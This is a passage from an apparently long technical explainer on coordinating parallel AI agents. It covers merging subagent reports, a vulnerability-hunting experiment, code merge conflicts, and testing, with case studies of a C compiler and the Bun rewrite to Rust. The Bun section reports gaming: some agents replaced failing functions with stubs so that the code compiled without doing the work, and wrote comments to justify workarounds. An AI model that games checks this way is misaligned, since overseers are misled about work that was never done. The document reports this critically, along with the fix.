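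In the same study, the first majority was right in 38.7% of discussions and the final answer in 55.8%, so discussion improved accuracy overall. But when the first majority was wrong, the group corrected it only about a third of the time. Agents in a correct minority changed the outcome in 5.8% of discussions and failed to do so in 13.5%. On ethics questions, discussion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 61.5%.

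Letting agents retrieve documents made the largest difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the group from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures. The agents also became more confident when they were wrong, so Pitre and colleagues advise against using confidence alone to decide which agent to trust. Lee and colleagues found confidence useful on BrowseComp but unrelated to the quality of long reports.

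A group can also lose a fact that only one member knows. This happened with most models in Anthropic's experiment, where groups chose between two options, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, in 400 trials per model. Anthropic compares the result with research on human groups, whose members often don't mention facts that only they know, or don't press them once a consensus has formed.

A fork can avoid much of this because one main agent receives all the reports, but only if the subagents return facts as well as recommendations. Suppose four subagents compare two suppliers and all find that the first is cheaper, but one also learns that the first supplier's license expires next month. If they return only recommendations, the main agent may see three for the first supplier and one for the second, without learning about the license. It would learn about the license if the brief asked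 for every fact that could change the decision.

### Two searches for security flaws

Agreement between agents matters less for a list of separate findings, because a valid finding is useful even if only one agent reports it. Anthropic compared two ways of using its model Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. In one, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code. In the other, 45 agents with identical prompts shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each finding from this group was new and valid.

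| | Independent agents | Coordinated agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Found by this method only | 9 | 254 |

The two methods had only 12 findings in common, and Anthropic calls them largely complementary. However, those 12 were more than half of what the independent agents found, so most of the findings made by only one method came from the coordinated agents. About half of the coordinated agents' findings were outside the core code that the independent agents searched. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per finding.

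The overlap can give a rough idea of how many vulnerabilities both searches missed. The coordinated agents found 12 of the independent agents' 21 vulnerabilities, or 57%. They found roughly 133 vulnerabilities in the core code. If that is also 57% of all the vulnerabilities there, the total is about 230, of which the two searches together found only about 140. The true total is probably higher, because both searches are likely to find the easiest vulnerabilities first.

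An arbiter suits this kind of union because it can judge each finding separately. But it can reject a real vulnerability, so the system should keep the rejected findings and the reasons for rejecting them.

### Merging internal state instead of text

In *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) present a way to merge subagents' results without passing them as text. When a model processes a token, it computes lists of numbers called keys and values. When it processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier text and the values to take information from that text. Software caches these numbers so that the model does not have to recompute them. In an ordinary merge, the main agent receives the subagents' reports as text and computes new keys and values for all of it.

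Their system, Parallel-Synthesis, reuses the subagents' caches in three steps:

1. It renumbers the tokens so that every report starts at the same position, n. Token r of each report then has position n + r, as if all the reports continued from one point.
2. A small trained network adjusts the cached numbers. It multiplies each key or value by one number and adds another, depending on the length of the report and the number of subagents.
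3. The software combines the adjusted caches, and the main agent writes its answer from them. A small trained addition to the model teaches it to read this unusual input.

No report comes first, so swapping two of them changes the result only through rounding. The main agent still produces text, so the result of merging in several stages can depend on which reports are merged together first.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with the model Qwen3-14B on nine datasets. It matched or exceeded ordinary text merging on seven and produced its first token 2.5 to 11 times sooner. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 46.7%, compared with 23.3% for text merging. Text merging did slightly better on GAIA's web research questions and on one of two coding datasets. Liu and colleagues suggest that text may represent search results and finished code more clearly.

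Without the training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 63.3% to 10%. The method requires all the agents to run on the same model and needs access to its internal state, so it is mainly an option for teams that run their own models. The cache does not make a subagent's claims more accurate, and the system still needs to store the original reports so that people can check them.

### Programs and judgment at the join

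Qi and colleagues argue that a program should perform the join when the task's structure is known. In their example, one subagent reviews each changed file and returns its findings in a fixed format. The program removes duplicates, sorts the findings by severity and decides which to show. If a subagent fails, the program can retry it, use a stronger model, or record the file as unreviewed. Developers can inspect these rules, and the same records always give the same result.

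The program can compare only what the records express in a common form. One subagent may write that a login page "reveals whether an email address exists", and another that its error messages "help attackers list accounts". These may describe the same flaw, but an exact comparison would keep both. A model also assigns the severity ratings, so they may be wrong even if the program sorts them consistently. With research reports, the main question is often whether two statements really conflict, and a program can't determine that from the wording alone.

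A join can use a model for these judgments and a program for everything else. The model decides whether two findings describe the same flaw, and the program records the decision, keeps both wordings and updates the count. If the decision is wrong, a person can correct it and run the merge again. The same mistake would be much harder to find in a free-form synthesis.

This arrangement needs more preparation than asking a model for a summary, and it may miss connections that the record has no field for. It is worth the effort when errors would have serious consequences or the same kind of merge happens often. For a quick overview, a model's summary with links to the original reports may be enough.

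### Keeping dissent, gaps and sources visible

The following procedure combines these methods for a report that has to be reliable:

1. **Save the originals.** The program stores every sub-result unchanged and gives each claim a number linked to its return record. Later steps refer to these numbers.
2. **Merge the simple parts with code.** The program adds up counts, joins lists and removes exact duplicates. It keeps the source of every copy.
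3. **Group the remaining claims.** A model marks claims about the same subject as equivalent, compatible or conflicting. It does this twice with the claims in a different order, and treats any pair with inconsistent labels as a possible conflict.
4. **Investigate conflicts.** The main agent compares dates, definitions and original sources. The instructions in *SearchSwarm* (2026) tell it to verify any information that would change the direction of the research.
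5. **Give a reason for every rejection.** One protocol in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) assigns an agent to accept or refute each minority claim with evidence. If the evidence settles nothing, both claims stay.
6. **Write from the numbered claims.** The model should read them in one pass if they fit, with extracts from the sources. If they don't fit, it should work by topic so that conflicting claims stay together.
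7. **Check the text against the list.** The program confirms that every factual sentence refers to a claim and that every claim appears either in the text or in a list of omissions. A reviewer checks that the sentences match their claims, and deletes or weakens those that go too far.
8. **Add the gaps with code.** The program attaches the list of missing parts and open conflicts, so the main agent can't leave them out. The research system in *MuninAI* (2026) similarly keeps its sub-questions in a list, which lets it report the unresolved ones to the user.

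For the disputed number of employees, the merged text could read: "The company had 9,400 employees on December 31, 2025, according to its annual report, which lists another 2,500 contractors. Its website gives 12,000, without a date or definition. That figure may include contractors, but neither source confirms this."

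## Merging code and testing the combined program

When subagents return changed files, the main agent needs one version of every function, whereas a merged report can include two conflicting claims side by side. The parts also have to work both separately and together when the program runs.

### What a clean merge establishes

Most teams merge code with git or similar version-control software. The software compares two separately edited branches of a project with the base, the version that both started from. If only one branch changed a line, the merged file takes that change. If both changed the same line in different ways, the software reports a conflict and leaves both versions in the file, between markers. The first row below is an example from *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021):

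| Base | First branch | Second branch | Merged line |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hello" | "hello" | "bye" | "bye" |
| "hello" | "hi" | "bye" | Textual conflict |

The software compares text without running the code, so a clean merge shows only that the branches did not edit the same lines in different ways. *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2011) reports that conflicts in open-source projects were frequent and persistent, and that many appeared only later, when the merged code failed to build or pass its tests. A longer version, *Early detection of collaboration conflicts and risks* (2013), covers nine projects with 3.4 million lines of code.

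Merge conflicts are classified by what reveals them. Version control reports textual conflicts. In a build conflict, the code merges cleanly but does not compile, and in a test conflict, it compiles but fails a test. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) adds production conflicts, which appear only when people use the software. All except textual conflicts are called semantic conflicts. Semantic conflicts are common in large projects. According to *Can Pre-trained Language Models be Used to Resolve Textual and Semantic Merge Conflicts?* (2021), they occurred daily in the development of Microsoft's Edge browser.

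Suppose that a shop's program has a function that returns an order number as text, such as "0042". Subagent A changes it to return the number 42, so that orders sort correctly. In another file, subagent B writes code that joins "Order " and the order number to print a label. Each subagent's tests pass on its own branch, and the branches merge cleanly because they changed different files. What happens next depends on the programming language:

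| Language | Result of the merge | Kind of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | The compiler refuses to join text and a number | Build |
| Python | The program starts, but stops with an error when it prints a label | Test, if a test prints a label |
| JavaScript | The program prints "Order 42" without an error | Test, if a test compares the exact label |

Rerunning B's tests on the merged code would catch the mistake in all three languages, as long as one of the tests checks for "Order 0042". Their earlier pass on B's branch doesn't rule out the mistake, because that branch did not yet include A's change. In one run by Lyu and colleagues, a subagent called another subagent's module with an argument it did not accept. This made 34 tests fail, and 80 minutes passed before a third subagent fixed it.

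The risk grows quickly with the number of branches. Suppose that any two branches have a 2% chance of a semantic conflict, independently of the other pairs. With n branches there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of at least one conflict is

1 − 0.98^(n(n − 1)/2)

That is 18% for 5 branches, 60% for 10 and 98% for 20.

### Fewer textual conflicts without better programs

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often two agents' changes work together. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in Python, TypeScript, Go and Rust. Each agent is assigned one feature to add and works in its own container. The agents can message each other, but neither can see the other's assignment. The researchers showed that the features are compatible by writing code that implements both, but in 77% of the tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict when merged.

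After both agents finish, git merges their changes, and a small model resolves conflicts that come only from formatting. The pair succeeds if the merged code passes the tests for both features. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent assigned both features.

Exchanging messages greatly reduced textual conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Some messages were vague or came too late, and agents also broke agreements they had made. A fork would usually do better, because a main agent can avoid giving two subagents overlapping work and can repair the merged code, and the models tested date from 2025. Still, the result shows that agents can learn to avoid editing the same lines without learning to write compatible code.

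Anthropic saw something similar in larger groups, when it gave swarms of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game using a shared forum and code repository. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often edited the same files and abandoned their changes when these conflicted. The share of changes they merged fell steeply as the swarm grew. With 80 agents, the two models proposed 876 and 980 changes but merged few.

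The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code. Giving the agents fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference. All the games were poor, with confusing user interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players. A high merge rate is weak evidence of a good program. Keeping agents to separate files is still sensible when the interfaces between the files are settled.

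### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

An executable check can keep a much larger group working towards the same goal. In early 2026, Carlini, of Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running on Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. Over two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of Linux for three families of processor.

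There was no main agent. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository, so that no other agent would take it. When an agent finished its task, it merged the others' changes into its copy before uploading its own. Textual conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

This worked well while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one agent would have.

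Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, an established C compiler. A script compiled most of Linux with GCC and a random selection of files with the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, and recompiling some of those with GCC narrowed it down. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files.

Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and disappeared when GCC compiled either one. Semantic conflicts between code changes are similar. Each change works with the old version of the other, but the two fail together, so testing each change separately can't find the conflict.

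Towards the end of the project, the agents frequently broke old features when they added new ones. Carlini then added continuous integration, which builds and tests each change automatically, and stricter rules for accepting changes. This helped, but later features and fixes still often broke something that had worked.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

The agents that rewrote Bun had a stronger check from the beginning. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and other software, including Claude Code, depends on it. In May 2026, its creator used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published that July, is his account of the work. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model that did much of the translation, a pre-release version of Claude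 Fable 5.

The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each stored value had to remain in memory and recorded this in a table. The guide and table settled many shared decisions before the fork.

Sumner first tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others reviewed it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers' only job was to find reasons the code was wrong. They saw the changes but not the translating agent's reasoning.

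Sharing a working copy, the folder that holds a project's files, among many agents caused problems that the trial had not revealed. About two minutes into the full run, one agent ran a git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Another ran the command that restores such changes, and a third command discarded uncommitted work. Because a separate working copy for every agent would have filled the disk, Sumner banned every git command except committing a specific file, and later divided the work among four working copies with 16 agents in each.

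At their fastest, these 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two reviewers checked every line, but none of the code ran yet. The next step was to divide it into about 100 separately compiled packages. Once the agents had removed circular dependencies between the packages, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors.

The workflow turned those errors into a list of tasks by running the compiler once for each package, saving the errors to a file and grouping them by source file. One agent fixed the errors, two reviewed the changes and another applied the corrections. To keep the agents from interfering with each other, the workflow did not let them run the compiler themselves.

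At first, some agents got rid of the errors by replacing the functions that caused them with stubs, which compile but don't do the work. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner changed the instructions so that reviewers would reject code that needed such a comment, and both problems stopped within hours. The compile check had become a bad target because agents could easily pass it without translating anything.

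The test suite was much harder to satisfy that way. It predated the rewrite and was written in TypeScript, so it could test both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it ran 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On May 14 the suite passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the rewrite after confirming by hand that the tests were actually running. No test had been skipped or deleted.

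The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, published in the software engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely cautions that the method needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. Many projects lack at least one of these.

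### What Bun's tests missed

The merge did not immediately put the new version in front of every user. Claude Code began using it on June 17, and the first stable release came on August 26, according to Willison (2026). By the time of Sumner's account, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Each one had passed the full test suite. These are four of them, with a test that could have caught each:

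| Fault | Effect | Test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary step was inside a debugging check, which Rust leaves out of release builds | Automatic reloading broke in some web projects | The same reload in a release build |
| A placeholder of 64 remained where the original used 2,048 | The limit on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded it | A very large project |
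| Rust's conversion function does not accept an odd number of bytes | Reading some text files crashed the program | A file with one extra byte |
| The program looked for color codes after inserting package names, not before | The name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | A comparison of the exact text on screen |

The placeholder was marked with a comment that a later phase would supply the right value. A search for such comments before the merge might have found the placeholder without any test.

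Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects to the reliance on tests. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's management, and the post is openly hostile, but the objection deserves an answer. Sumner left Zig because of a long list of bugs that the test suite had not prevented. Kelley asks why the same suite should be good enough for a million lines of new code that nobody had reviewed.

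Part of the answer is that the suite only had to show that the rewrite behaved like the old version. It found thousands of differences along the way, but a suite can be good at this and still miss rare memory errors. Two agents also reviewed each change, and Sumner compared a lot of the code by hand, so "unreviewed" is too strong. But the reviewing agents ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the code, so they probably shared some blind spots, and no person read everything.

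Kelley is right that passing the suite did not show that the rewrite was free of new faults, because it introduced at least 19 regressions, counting only those people had noticed. Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, but the two figures aren't comparable because some of the fixes came from work done after the merge.

The two accounts also disagree about fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Sumner writes that the team already fuzzed parts of the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley recalls the team saying on calls that it did no fuzzing. After the merge, the team began fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

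### Damage that stored tests do not reach

Lyu and colleagues provide more systematic evidence that tests can pass after a harmful change. The edits to shared code described earlier, which they call coupling breaks, made programs reject valid input, and the agents' own tests almost always missed the problem.

These breaks also happen when an agent works alone. They made up 15 of the 22 breaks with a known cause in runs with subagents, and 15 of 27 in single-agent runs. Only 6 of the 15 in runs with subagents involved a subagent's code. The main agent caused most of the 15, often by editing shared code when no subagent was working on it.

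The compiler project, solar, shows why repeating old tests is not enough. After changing shared code, the main agent ran 31 saved cases and later 20 saved inputs from random testing, and all of them passed. But 160 hidden tests that had passed at minute 60 were failing at minute 90, and 157 of them never passed again in that run. Every saved input was a one-line program with an empty function, so none reached the faulty checks.

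Lyu and colleagues then gave the broken code to four new sessions. All four wrote their own longer test programs, and each found the first fault within 4 to 38 minutes. The model and the code were the same as before, so the sessions probably found the fault because they used new inputs.

Across 12 runs with subagents, the researchers found 30 periods in which the program lost at least five tests and did not recover them promptly. In 11 of these, an agent reran a large stored set of inputs and found no difference from the reference program. Those 11 periods account for 54% of the lost tests.

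A missing part can be even harder to notice than a broken one. When no agent wrote the interface giving the Lua libraries access to the core's call stack, version control showed no conflict because there was no code to conflict. Tests of the individual libraries might also miss the gap, so finding it takes a test that runs a library together with the core.

### Merging in small steps

These cases support the following procedure for a partition join of code:

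1. **Save a version that works.** Record which tests it passes. Each subagent should start from this version and return its changes on a separate branch.
2. **Merge one branch at a time.** Begin with shared code and interfaces, so that later branches can adapt to them. A new failure then involves the latest branch, alone or in combination with an earlier one.
3. **Rebuild from a fresh copy.** This catches leftover conflict markers and files that exist only on one subagent's computer. Check that functions contain real code, and build the version that users will receive as well as the debugging version.
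4. **Run tests that the authors did not write.** Include the project's existing tests, the caller's examples and every merged subagent's tests. Compare the number of tests that ran with the number before the merge, because a skipped test can look like a passing one.
5. **Try new inputs.** For every change to shared code, list the features that use it and write at least one realistic input for each. An agent that has not seen the author's tests is more likely to choose different ones.
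6. **Go back if something breaks.** Undo the last merge, save the failing input as a test, and send it to a subagent together with the current code.

Someone who has already merged 20 branches at once can still use binary search to find the branch at which a failure first appears. They rebuild and test with only the first 10 branches, then with the first 15 if that version works or the first 5 if it fails, and continue narrowing the range in the same way. The search takes about five builds. If the failure is a semantic conflict, that branch may conflict with any of the earlier ones.

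Running a full test suite after every merge can take too long. Carlini let agents run a random 1% or 10% of the tests instead. Each agent had its own sample and reused it every time, so it could recognize a new failure. If a change breaks five tests, a 10% sample includes at least one of them about 41% of the time. With sixteen agents using different samples, at least one would almost certainly detect the problem once they had all merged the change. A main agent working alone should run the full suite at least after every few merges and before it delivers the program.

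Giving agents tests from outside can help as much as adding more agents. In one experiment on sqlparse, a library for reading database queries, Lyu and colleagues gave the agents 93 of the 461 hidden tests and scored the results on the other 368. The single agent scored 86.7% with the extra tests and 71.5% without them. Runs with subagents scored 86.1% and 87.0% with the tests, compared with 82.0% without the tests, so having subagents was no longer an advantage once the tests were supplied. The experiment covered one library and very few runs, but supplying some tests is easy to try.

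In a long run from the same study, the code for the file-comparison program delta passed 747 of 949 tests after two and a half hours. The main agent then merged a subagent's branch into a single file of 7,455 lines and left unresolved conflict markers in it. The program no longer compiled, and its final score was zero. A rule to deliver the last version that built and passed its tests would have saved the earlier result.

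### What passing tests cannot show

If one in 100 real inputs triggers a fault, 300 tests chosen at random from real use would miss it only about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. But people and agents rarely choose test inputs at random, so the number of passing tests means little unless you know how varied they are. On solar, even a million one-line programs would not have revealed a fault that takes at least two lines to trigger.

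A test can also pass because another program did part of the work. Carlini's compiler builds a version of Linux that starts on ordinary x86 computers, but one early stage of startup needs compact 16-bit code. The compiler's output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so the agents used GCC for it instead. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would pass even though the compiler didn't do the whole job. Catching this requires removing GCC from the computer before the test runs.

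Other qualities need separate measurements. The same compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, but the programs it produces with all optimizations on are less efficient than GCC's with all optimizations off. In Bun, about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is partly responsible for avoiding memory errors. These blocks need their own review because neither a successful build nor a passing test suite shows that they are correct.
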